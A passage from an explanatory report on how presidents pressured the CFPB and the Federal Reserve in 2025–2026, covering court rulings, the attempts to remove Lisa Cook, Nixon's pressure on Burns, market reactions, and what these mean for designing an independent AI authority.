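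The third judge, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia on 25 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, she pointed out that the Office of Legal Counsel had subtracted only the Fed's interest payments from its income and ignored its other expenses, so the resulting figure was neither revenue nor profit in the usual sense. Aiken also held that the director has a duty to request the money, and that by refusing, Vought had taken over Congress's power to decide what the government spends. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes this as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute.

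The Fed was profitable again by the time Aiken ruled, but she refused to dismiss the case because the Fed could lose money again, which would revive the dispute. The winning states described her decision as an order to request funds. According to *National Law Review*, however, she canceled Vought's decisions and declared them unlawful but issued no injunction on funding, because the fiscal year was almost over. The bureau had not appealed any of the three rulings when that account appeared, so no appeals court had decided what "combined earnings" means.

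### What a hostile director could do

The rulings got the bureau something near the minimum it needed to meet its legal duties. Vought requested $145 million in January 2026, though he said he disagreed with Jackson, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). The Fed's accounts record another $76 million in the second quarter. Today's General Counsel's *Understanding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Funding Crossroads* gives $279.6 million as the bureau's estimate of what it needed in fiscal 2026 just to do what the law requires.

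They could not choose who would spend it. When Vought reached the legal time limit for acting heads on 1 August 2026, his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over. Paoletta is also general counsel of the White House budget office, which Vought runs. Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role* advises companies to expect no change in priorities. The Senate Banking Committee approved Trump's nominee for permanent director, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September. The Senate had not yet scheduled a final vote, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB*.

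The layoffs also remained in court. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let the administration immediately carry out a smaller layoff plan and sent the plan back to Jackson for review. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the proposed cut at about half of the remaining staff, while Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, puts it at nearly two-thirds.

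For fourteen years, the bureau's funding worked as its designers intended, and members of Congress who disliked the bureau could not cut its budget through the yearly spending bills. But the designers had assumed that the director would want the money. Once the president could choose the director, the right to draw on the Fed went to someone who did not want to use it.

Congress could write a better rule for an AI authority by making the payments automatic, so that nobody had to request them. It could also forbid acting heads, as the law already does for Fed governors. Vought ran the bureau as acting head for almost eighteen months without a Senate vote on his appointment. A board with staggered terms would slow a takeover further, but only if presidents could not dismiss its members at will, as they have been able to do with most such boards since June 2026.

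Even automatic payments would not force a director to hire examiners or open investigations. The CFPB survived because employees who were losing their jobs and states that relied on its complaint data sued on its behalf. It is less clear who could sue if the head of an AI authority took the money and stopped testing new systems. The companies would have little reason to complain, and members of the public might struggle to prove that the lack of testing had harmed them.

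## How did the president try to gain control of the Fed in 2025 and 2026?

President Trump wanted lower interest rates but could not order them, so he put pressure on the people who set them. He publicly attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and his Justice Department opened criminal investigations of Powell and Governor Lisa Cook. He appointed his economic adviser, Stephen Miran, to the Board, and later replaced Powell as chair with Kevin Warsh. He also tried to fire Cook, but in early December 2026 she was still a governor, and the Fed was raising rates.

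### Public pressure on Powell

Trump had chosen Powell as chair in his first term. In April 2025 he wrote that Powell's termination could not come fast enough, but a few days later he said he had no intention of firing him. In July he talked with a group of House Republicans about firing Powell, then said he was unlikely to do it unless Powell had to leave for fraud.

Fraud might count as cause for dismissal, unlike a disagreement about interest rates. Trump's administration found a possible cause in the renovation of the Fed's headquarters, whose expected cost had risen from $1.9 billion to about $2.5 billion. The Fed blamed asbestos and more expensive materials. Administration officials accused Powell of extravagance and of misleading the Senate about the plans when he testified in June 2025. On 24 July Trump toured the building site with him and told reporters that the cost had reached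 $3.1 billion. Powell replied, on camera, that Trump was including a third building, which the Fed had finished five years earlier.

### The investigation of Powell

In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas about Powell's testimony on the renovation. Powell disclosed the subpoenas in a video statement on 11 January and said prosecutors were threatening him with criminal charges because the Fed had set interest rates on its own judgment rather than following the president's preferences.

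A federal judge threw out the subpoenas in March, finding that their main purpose was to press Powell to lower rates or resign. The Justice Department closed the inquiry in April without charging him.

Powell stayed on as a governor when his term as chair ended in May, so the inquiry failed if its aim was to get him off the Board.

### Miran and Warsh

Presidents ordinarily influence the Fed by filling vacancies. Governor Adriana Kugler created one in August 2025 by resigning about six months before her term ended. Trump chose Miran, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him on 15 September, the day before an FOMC meeting began. Miran took unpaid leave from his White House job instead of resigning, so for a time he served on the Board with a job under the president to return to. At each of his first three meetings, he voted to cut interest rates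 by half a percentage point, but the committee cut them by a quarter of a point.

In January 2026, Trump picked Warsh, a governor from 2006 to 2011, for the job, and Warsh became chair in May. Powell stayed on the Board, so Warsh took Miran's seat, and Trump still had three appointees among the seven governors. A fourth would give his appointees a majority, and with it the power over Reserve Bank presidents that worries David Wilcox. Cook's term runs until January 2038, so unless she left early, Trump could get her seat only by removing her.

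Trump talks to Warsh more often than he talked to Powell, who rarely met with him and usually did so only when Trump insisted. On 3 December 2026, Trump said that Warsh had called that morning to praise the economy. Trump then asked for lower rates, five days before the FOMC was due to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026), it was unclear whether the two had discussed the coming decision. The Fed publishes a calendar of Warsh's scheduled meetings, but earlier calls that Trump revealed were missing from it. Powell disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed.

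Private calls are harder to judge than public attacks, because nobody outside the conversation could tell if a president had persuaded a chair. The calls may be harmless, and past presidents also spoke to Fed chairs, though not often.

### The first attempt to fire Cook

The accusation against Cook came from William Pulte, a Trump ally who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 15 August 2025 he wrote to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that Cook had "falsified bank documents and property records" to get better loan terms, according to Good Morning America. Pulte said he had relied on public information, but he would not discuss the tip that had led him to look.

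Ten days later, Trump (2025) told Cook in *Letter to Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook Notifying Her of Her Dismissal* that he had found sufficient cause and was removing her "effective immediately." He attached Pulte's referral, according to The Deep Dive's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Says She Will "Not Resign"*. No court or prosecutor had tested the accusation by then.

The next day the House Financial Services Committee said it would look into the allegations, as Roll Call's *House panel says it will examine allegations against Fed’s Cook* (2025) reported. Cook refused to leave. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said the president was acting "based solely on a referral letter", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Moves to Fire Fed’s Cook, Setting Up Legal Fight* (2025).

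Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, told reporters on 27 August that Cook should take leave while the courts decided. He added that her failure to do so "suggests that she is partisan" (Washington Times, 2025). In October 2026 Trump put Hassett on the committee that would investigate her.

Cook sued the president and the Board, asking the court to declare that she was still a governor and to stop the Board from treating her as anything else. The Justice Department meanwhile opened a criminal investigation of the mortgage documents. Her lawyers said the administration was "scrambling to invent new justifications" for firing her.

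On 9 September Judge Jia Cobb issued a preliminary injunction that kept Cook in office while the case continued. On 15 September an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction and the Senate confirmed Miran, so both Cook and Miran could take part in that week's FOMC meeting. On 1 October the Supreme Court also left Cook in place until it could hear arguments in January, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2025).

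On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump's removal of Cook take effect, because he had not given her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court stressed that nobody had yet established the facts, and it did not decide whether Trump had cause to dismiss her. In a footnote, it said that nothing prevented him from "trying again" if he followed the proper procedure.

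The injunction protected Cook more than the words "for cause" could have alone, because it kept her in office during the ten months before the Supreme Court ruled. Without it, Trump could have asked the Senate to confirm a replacement, and a later victory might have brought her little more than back pay. Members of an AI authority would need the same quick access to a court that could keep them in their jobs.

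### What Cook signed

The dispute concerns two mortgages Cook took out in the summer of 2021, before she joined the Fed, one for a house in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the other for a condominium in Atlanta. According to Pulte's referral, Cook promised to live in the Michigan house as her primary residence for the next year, then made the same promise about the Atlanta property two weeks later. Lenders often charge less for a primary residence, so a borrower has a reason to claim one falsely. The White House also alleges that she later rented out the Atlanta property, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

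Cook denies fraud. Her lawyers set out her account in a letter to Bondi, which Rubin, Faulders and Mallin (2025) reported on 17 November 2025 in *Lisa Cook's attorneys call mortgage fraud allegations 'baseless'*. The lawyers accused Pulte of a "purposeful omission". The Journal's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* gives the details of her account. Her lawyers wrote that Cook had lived mostly in the Ann Arbor house since buying it in 2005, and so was right to call it her primary residence when she refinanced it in June 2021. A July document also described the Atlanta condominium as her primary residence, which Lowell called an "isolated notation". In May she had told the same lender that the condominium was a vacation home, and she later listed it as a second home in federal filings for her confirmation.

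If Lowell is right about the May application, it is strong evidence that Cook did not intend to deceive the lender, which already knew how she planned to use the property. It does not explain why she signed the July document. A court would probably also ask whether the lender relied on that document and whether it gave her a cheaper loan because of it.

Cook says the mortgage accusation is a pretext and that Trump wants her out because she would not vote for lower rates. The timing makes this plausible. Trump was demanding rate cuts when Pulte made his referral, and Trump acted on it within ten days. But even if Trump's motive was her vote, Cook may have signed an inaccurate document. Prosecutors have not charged her with a crime, and no court has decided whether she made a false statement or, if she did, whether she meant to.

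Whether or not the mortgage allegations are true, protecting officials from being fired except for cause gives a hostile administration a reason to search their records for misconduct. Members of an AI authority would also have mortgages and tax returns to investigate, and probably past jobs at, or investments in, the companies they regulated.

### The second attempt

The same day, Trump wrote that the Supreme Court had sent the case back "on a strictly procedural basis", and he promised to "take appropriate action immediately", according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

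On 5 August 2026, the White House sent Cook a letter giving her 21 days to answer in writing (Mena and English, *White House renews its attempt to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). The letter, signed by Dan Scavino, a deputy chief of staff, largely repeated the old allegations. In it, the White House said that she might have committed crimes punishable by up to 30 years in prison, but also argued that even if her conduct was not a felony, it appeared to show "gross negligence in financial transactions" (NPR, *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*).

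The charge of negligence is easier to support than the charge of fraud, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. Cook's lawyers replied shortly before the deadline that she had made an "inadvertent error", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fed governor Lisa Cook defends herself against mortgage fraud allegations*. They added that the president and a third of his cabinet had reportedly made the same mistake. Calling it an inadvertent error answers the charge of fraud but concedes part of the charge of negligence. The White House would still have to show that carelessness with a private mortgage, before she took office, justifies removing a governor.

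Trump then created a committee to tell him whether he had cause to remove Cook, through a memorandum dated 7 October, The White House's *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026). Its members are Hassett; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics. According to KSAT's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026), Sonderling is also Trump's choice to lead the Labor Department.

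The memorandum said that Cook "shall appear" for questioning at the White House, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*. The hearing would last at most four hours and be closed to the public, though the White House would publish a transcript. Cook could bring a lawyer, make arguments, and submit documents and written witness statements. Justice Department staff could question her on the committee's behalf, according to CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud*. The department had also opened a criminal investigation, so anything she said might help prosecutors.

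The memorandum set the hearing for 5 November, though the Los Angeles Times later gave the original date as 6 November and Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 5 December. In a letter of 13 October, Lowell told the White House counsel, William Scharf, that Cook would be at official meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing and could not appear until after the FOMC met on 8 and 9 December. He also objected that Hassett had already said the president had cause to fire her.

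The White House agreed to a later date but kept Hassett. It warned Cook on 3 November that the committee might "draw adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Three days later, the two sides told Judge Cobb that the hearing would take place on 14 December, though they were still negotiating how it would work. They asked her to pause the lawsuit until then and promised an update in early January, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

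On 17 November Cook's lawyers released a letter saying she would not attend the White House hearing. Lowell called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" and argued that Cook had a duty to the Fed not to take part in an unfair hearing. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* presents the refusal as conditional, so she might still appear if the White House changed the terms. Trump officials have threatened to hold the hearing without her.

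If Cook had attended, she would have helped the White House show that it had given her a fair chance to respond, but her refusal lets it argue that she turned the chance down. The White House may also point to her answer in August, because the Supreme Court did not require an in-person hearing and suggested that written submissions might be enough. Cook can reply that an opportunity to respond means little if the president has already made up his mind.

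Warsh has stayed out of the dispute. When a reporter asked him on 28 October whether he or the Fed would be involved in the hearing, he said, "not to my knowledge."

If Trump fires Cook again after the hearing, the courts may finally have to decide whether the mortgage documents give him cause to remove her. Even if he wins in court, the Senate would have to confirm her replacement, and his party lost control of Congress in the November elections.

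### What happened to interest rates

In the summer of 2025, Trump said that interest rates were at least three percentage points too high. The Fed cut its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in each of September, October and December, to about 3.6 percent. It then left the rate unchanged until 16 September 2026, when the FOMC voted unanimously to raise it to about 3.9 percent, the first increase in three years. Cook, Powell, Warsh and Trump's other appointees voted for the increase.

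Trump blamed the rest of the committee for the rate increase and excused Warsh, though he said Warsh should have voted against it. The Fed held rates steady in October. In early December, investors expected another increase at the 8–9 December meeting because inflation was above the Fed's 2 percent target and seemed to be getting worse. Prices excluding food and energy had risen 3.3 percent in the year to September, the fastest pace in three years, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*.

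It is unclear from these decisions how much Trump's pressure affected the Fed. The Fed cut rates in 2025, as Trump wanted, but hiring had slowed, which is an ordinary reason to cut. It raised rates in 2026 against his wishes, but it might have done so sooner if he had left it alone.

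## How much protection do custom and financial markets give?

Before 2025, presidents left Fed officials in their jobs even where the law may not have required it. The statute requires cause to remove a governor but sets no similar requirement for demoting a chair to ordinary governor. A president could arguably have done this at any time, but none did.

Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions of Agency Independence*, explains this restraint by what lawyers in Britain and Canada call a convention, an unwritten rule that officials follow because they expect political punishment for breaking it or because they have come to believe in it. He argues that legal protection from dismissal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to be independent in practice. His best example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The law gives its commissioners no such protection,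 but when John McCain said during the 2008 presidential campaign that he would fire its chair, commentators mocked him because they wrongly believed that a president couldn't. Vermeule thinks their mockery strengthened the convention. In 2010 even the Supreme Court decided a case on the assumption that the commissioners had protection, because both sides agreed that they did.

Vermeule expects a president who fired the Fed's chair to face a public and financial backlash, but he attributes much of the chair's protection to the Senate, which would have to confirm a successor. Congress is usually bad at punishing presidents because it has to pass something to do so, and majorities are hard to assemble. But senators can punish a president simply by not acting on a nomination. They can also use the confirmation hearing to ask why the last chair was fired.

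A convention against interference may only lead presidents to hide it. According to a long-running Washington story, Ronald Reagan's aides quietly pressed Paul Volcker to leave in 1987, although Reagan could have declined to reappoint him. (Volcker denied that anyone had pushed him.) Similarly, custom may explain why Trump cited accusations about Cook's mortgages, rather than her votes, when he tried to remove her in 2025, even though he attacked Powell's decisions openly. The law also gave him a reason to do this, so it is hard to say how much custom influenced him.

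In 2013 Vermeule called it "currently unimaginable" that a president would fire a Fed chair over economic policy, though he thought the custom could be broken. In 2025 a president discussed such a firing with members of Congress.

### Why Congress would defend the Fed

A custom based on fear of punishment lasts only while someone is willing to punish. Binder and Spindel, in *The Myth of Independence*, argue that the Fed and Congress depend on each other, and so call the Fed's independence a myth. They object that the usual account, in which lawmakers delegate control of interest rates to resist the temptation to inflate, reflects the experience of the 1970s and 1980s. Earlier, falling prices were more often the problem. The usual account also overlooks the role of financial crises in the Fed's creation.

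In their view, the arrangement has a more immediate benefit for lawmakers, who can blame the Fed when the economy does badly, as Publishers Weekly puts it in a review of their book. The Fed, in turn, needs political support from Congress to carry out unpopular policies.

Congress is important to the Fed's protection in both Vermeule's account and Binder and Spindel's, but its reasons for acting differ. Vermeule's account implies that members of Congress may defend the Fed because they think a president has broken the rules, while Binder and Spindel's implies that members will defend the Fed when they find it useful and may lose interest when they, like the president, want lower rates.

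### Confirmation votes in 2025 and 2026

The Senate passed up an early chance to punish Trump for trying to fire Cook. Three weeks after his letter to her, it confirmed his nominee, Miran, to the Board.

After Powell disclosed in January 2026 that prosecutors had subpoenaed the Fed, Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every Fed nominee until the matter was resolved. Lisa Murkowski, another Republican senator, publicly questioned the basis for the inquiry on 12 January, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Financial markets appear unrattled for now* (2026).

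The senators who objected had leverage because Trump wanted a new chair in May. Republicans had a two-seat majority on the committee, so one of them could have created a tie by voting with the Democrats. The Justice Department closed the inquiry a month before Warsh took over, which is roughly what Vermeule would have predicted. But a judge had already thrown out the subpoenas, so the department might have given up even if no senator had objected.

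The Senate's power to reject nominees does not stop a president from removing sitting governors. If the courts had let Trump remove Cook, his three appointees would have made up half of a six-member Board without another Senate vote. This defense also depends on which party controls the Senate, and Trump's party lost its majority there in the November 2026 elections.

### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon got the interest rates he wanted without firing anyone. He blamed rising unemployment for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election, and he remembered that Arthur Burns, a Republican economist, had warned him about it and recommended easier credit. Nixon chose Burns to lead the Fed from February 1970. Soon after announcing the choice, according to an aide's memoir, Nixon told Burns he knew there was "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and asked him to visit privately.

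Abrams (2006), in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, transcribed Nixon's secretly recorded conversations about monetary policy. In October 1971 Nixon told Burns that he was worried about losing the next election. Burns replied that banks already had plenty of money to lend. In December, with unemployment at 6 percent, Burns called Nixon to report that he had lowered the rate at which the Fed lends to banks, partly to put the FOMC "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps. "Just kick 'em in the rump a little," Nixon said. In February 1972 Nixon told Burns he didn't really care what the Fed did in April, because decisions made then would come too late to affect the November vote.

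Nixon and his budget director, George Shultz, also made sure Burns knew that the president would choose the other governors. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later wrote that officials leaked a plan to enlarge the Board so that Nixon could appoint a majority of it. They also planted a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay raise, when he had suggested a pay cut.

The Fed's main interest rate fell from 8.7 percent at the start of 1970 to 4.1 percent two years later, and Nixon won re-election in 1972 by a landslide. Inflation was 3.6 percent that year, while the government was controlling wages and prices. It reached 11.8 percent in 1974, after the controls ended.

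Burns may have cut rates because he thought it was the right policy. Many economists believed that 6 percent unemployment left room for the economy to grow, and Burns had concluded that tight money was no longer slowing inflation. He had called for wage and price controls since May 1970, at first against Nixon's wishes, and with the controls in place he could use interest rates to reduce unemployment. Abrams doubts that anyone will ever settle the question of his motives. *The Political Business Cycle*, a later paper on the tapes, makes the firmer claim that Nixon manipulated Burns.

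The FOMC's votes suggest that Burns wanted lower rates than many of his colleagues. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) counts 22 dissenting votes between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, 20 of them for tighter policy. Of the 17 dissents between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 were for easier policy. Burns's diary vividly describes Nixon's pressure, but Drechsel found no passage in which Burns admits to giving in.

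### What the pressure cost

To estimate the economic effects of political pressure on the Fed, Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count their meetings and calls with Fed officials. He found more than 800, including 160 for Nixon and 6 for Bill Clinton. These contacts don't prove pressure, since a president might call the Fed chair for advice in a recession.

Drechsel therefore used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each quarter's contacts, interest rates, prices and output from their past values. He then searched the changes the model could not predict for a pattern in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices rise. He also required this pattern to account for most of the jump in contacts in the second half of 1971, when the tapes and the diary suggest that Nixon's motives were political.

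In the model, ten extra contacts in one quarter lower short-term interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Half that pressure would be 17 contacts, so its effect would be:

increase in prices = (17 ÷ 10) × 4% = 6.8%

That is about 0.7 percent a year over a decade. Drechsel finds little sign that output grew faster or unemployment fell, so the public paid higher prices for no lasting benefit.

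The estimate is imprecise. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the figure above 8 percent, and the latest one has a wide statistical range. The calculation also treats all 17 contacts as pressure. Other events in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold, could also have affected prices. Drechsel therefore looked for a general inflationary shock in that year without using the data on contacts, and found that its effect on prices soon faded. He got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

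The model also has a more basic limit. It assumes that pressure initially lowers interest rates and raises prices, so it can estimate how large and lasting the damage is when pressure succeeds, but not how often the Fed resists.

### How investors might punish interference

Investors did not punish Nixon at the time. According to Abrams, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 7.9 percent at the start of 1970 to 5.9 percent at the start of 1972. The country had been in recession, price controls were holding inflation down, and the White House tapes were still secret.

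In theory, investors who see a president taking control of the Fed should make him regret it. A bond's yield is the return an investor earns by buying it at today's price. The yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the ten years, plus extra compensation for risks such as inflation. Suppose a president forces a cut of one percentage point that investors expect to last two years. This lowers the ten-year average by 0.2 points. But if investors also demand 0.5 points more because they fear inflation, the yield goes up:

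change in ten-year yield = (−1 × 2 ÷ 10) + 0.5 = +0.3 percentage points

The government then pays more to borrow, and so do home buyers, because mortgage rates tend to follow long-term yields. According to Axios' *Trump's Fed independence paradox* (2025), the more control Trump won over the Fed, the more he risked a jump in long-term rates. But if investors in the example had demanded only 0.1 points more, the ten-year yield would have fallen by 0.1 points, and the president would have gotten both the rate cut and cheaper borrowing.

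If market discipline is working, an attack on the Fed should lower short-term yields, raise long-term ones and weaken the dollar. It should also raise inflation compensation, the gap between the yields on ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones.

### Market reactions in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how prices moved after three of the attacks on the Fed. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The July figures come from Fortune (2025) and Scheid (2025), the August figures from *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?*, and the January figure from GMT8 Press' *Wall Street Alert*.

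| Event | Time window | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that Trump might fire Powell, 16 July 2025 | About an hour | S&P 500 down 0.6%, Nasdaq down 0.8%; short-term yields and the dollar also fell |
| Trump's letter dismissing Cook, 25 August 2025 | Next trading day | 30-year yield up 3 basis points, dollar down about 0.25%, S&P 500 up 0.41% |
| Powell discloses the subpoenas, 11 January 2026 | Next trading day | Long-term yields up about 2 basis points |

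The effect of the April 2025 threats is much harder to measure. They came about two weeks after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which had already shaken stock and bond markets. Investors were unsure whether the tariffs would raise prices once or cause lasting inflation, so either the tariffs or the threats could have caused a rise in inflation compensation that month.

Of the four episodes, the July one shows the market's reaction most clearly. Stocks fell when the reports appeared and recovered when Trump said he was not planning to fire Powell, so quickly that other news is an unlikely explanation. But the drop was small as well as brief, since stock indexes often move by 0.6 percent in a day for no obvious reason.

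After the Cook letter, long-term yields rose relative to short-term ones, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. Reports disagree on whether the ten-year yield rose or fell. *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* reports that it fell that Tuesday, while a news story by Francesco Canepa reports that it rose 2.5 basis points to 4.30 percent. The two reports may refer to different times of day. Investment Officer found a more worrying figure, a gap of more than 60 basis points between 30-year and 10-year yields, when the norm is below 20. One day's news cannot explain a gap that large. Morningstar's *Trump’s Pressure on Fed Is Just the Latest US Policy Concern* lists other reasons for investors to worry that month, including the trade war, the growing budget deficit and Trump's firing of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

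In January 2026 the government sold ten-year bonds on the first trading day after Powell's statement, and demand was solid. Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026) records that the ten-year yield rose and the dollar fell after the news, but the rise in yields had partly reversed by the next afternoon.

These movements cost the government little. On $1 trillion of new debt, an extra 3 basis points adds $300 million a year in interest, which would not deter a president who thought lower interest rates would win him an election.

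### Studies of repeated pressure

One day's prices can move for many reasons, so researchers have averaged over many episodes. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) studied Trump's first-term tweets criticizing the Fed. They used the price of federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the Fed's main interest rate in a later month. They compared the price just before each tweet with the price five minutes after it, which left little time for other news to affect the price.

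On average, each tweet lowered the expected interest rate by 0.26 basis points. Since the Fed usually moves its rate by 25 basis points, this is roughly equivalent to a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a cut. Over a full day the average effect was about 2 basis points, though a longer window includes more unrelated news. Investors evidently thought Trump could influence the Fed.

Trump faced no penalty from financial markets for attacking the Fed. Within minutes of his tweets, yields fell on government bonds of every maturity up to 30 years, and stock prices rose. The attacks made it slightly cheaper for the government to borrow. Inflation was low at the time, so investors may have welcomed the prospect of lower rates without worrying much about higher prices.

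Bianchi and his co-authors also found that the Fed's actual interest rate fell after the tweets, by much more than the immediate change in expectations. They suggest that the tweets could have influenced the Fed through investors, even if officials ignored Trump himself. Fed officials pay close attention to investors' expectations because a surprise decision can disrupt markets. If a tweet convinces investors that a cut is coming, officials may find it harder not to cut. In that case, financial markets would transmit the president's pressure to the Fed instead of protecting it.

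*Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) covers a much longer period. It uses three AI language models to find public comments by US politicians on the Fed in Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025, and keeps those on which at least two models agreed. Calls for lower rates reduced the rate investors expected over the next three months by about one basis point and weakened the dollar, but did not change inflation compensation. Only presidents' comments had a measurable effect, and it was larger outside Trump's two terms than during them.

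Baretti and colleagues conclude that investors expected the Fed to yield somewhat to pressure in the short run but still trusted it to control inflation. This would explain why investors did not punish the pressure. It also means that presidents who asked for lower rates, on average, moved market expectations in the direction they wanted.

In preliminary work summarized by Baretti and colleagues, Frankovic and Karau (2026) found that investors again expected lower short-term rates after Trump's second-term interventions, but that stocks and the dollar fell while gold and expected market volatility rose. Stocks had risen after similar attacks in his first term. The reaction probably changed because Trump was now threatening to remove officials as well as complaining about their decisions. If the finding holds up, it is better evidence of market discipline than anything from his first term.

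### What calm markets mean

Calm markets could mean that investors don't care about the Fed's independence, or that they don't expect Trump to succeed. A bond's price depends on how bad an event would be and on how likely investors think it is, so a terrible event that looks unlikely may hardly move it:

change in yield ≈ change in probability × effect on the yield if it happens

The small rise in long-term yields in January 2026 is compatible with investors fearing a much larger rise if Powell were removed. According to Econbrowser, the odds on the betting site Kalshi that he would lose his job early rose from 8 to 16.5 percent after he disclosed the subpoenas, then fell back to about 8. If bond investors made the same judgment, a rise of 2 basis points would imply that they expected his removal to raise long-term yields by about 24 basis points (2 ÷ 0.085). The true figure could be quite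 different, because the odds and the yield may not have peaked together and other news affects yields.

Investors had reason to be confident. During the Powell inquiry, the asset manager State Street argued that institutions had held firm each time, citing the court orders that protected Cook and the Board's renewal of nearly all the Reserve Bank presidents. In late June 2026, the credit rating agency S&P Global kept the US government's rating at AA+, citing the Fed's "institutional strength and credibility", according to Fortune (2026). It also cited the strong economy and tariff revenue.

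A strategist at Robeco (2025), another asset manager, thought investors might be underestimating the danger. The July episode is evidence that they weren't ignoring it completely, since they sold as soon as Powell's dismissal seemed close. But nobody can tell whether they sold enough without knowing what a Fed under presidential control would have done.

If State Street's explanation is correct, investors stayed calm because they expected judges and Fed officials to protect the Fed, which is a problem for anyone relying on markets to protect it. A similar problem arises when investors expect a president to back down, because they don't sell, and he then has less reason to back down. Econbrowser suggests that bets on a retreat explain part of the recovery in yields in January 2026. It also credits the bond market and a few Republican senators with causing a slight retreat by the White House,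 so even a small market reaction may have helped.

Investors can react only to pressure they know about. They learned of the threats to Powell within minutes, but the public did not hear Nixon's conversations with Burns until long after the inflation had arrived. Trump's private calls to Warsh are an intermediate case, because he has mentioned some of them in public.

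## Could Congress lawfully give an AI authority the Fed's protection from removal?

Congress could copy the Fed's removal rule into a law creating an AI authority, but courts would probably strike the rule down if the authority could give orders to AI companies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss at will the leaders of agencies that exercise executive power, which includes enforcing laws against private firms. It made an exception for the Fed because of a tradition of independent central banking that is older than the Constitution. An AI authority that gave orders to companies would exercise executive power without a comparable tradition to justify an exception.

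### The rule for most agencies

Lawyers call an agency independent if a statute limits the president's power to remove its leaders for political reasons, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. From 1935 to 2026, such limits rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

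The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the commission mostly helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by hearing charges against companies. It called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commissioners held none of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president.

Over the next fifty years the Court reclassified most of that work. It held in 1976 that suing to enforce a law is an executive task, and in 1983 that writing rules for private conduct is too. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive even in 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, more recent opinions had openly questioned whether *Humphrey's* still made sense.

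In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's*. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's*.

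Chief Justice Roberts repeated his argument from *Seila Law* that the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise executive power for him. Otherwise, he reasoned, voters would not know whom to blame when officials used that power badly. Roberts also relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which was then creating the government's departments. James Madison argued that the president already had the power to dismiss department heads, and Congress dropped a clause that seemed to grant it. The Court adopted Madison's view in 1926, in a dispute over the postmaster of Portland, Oregon.

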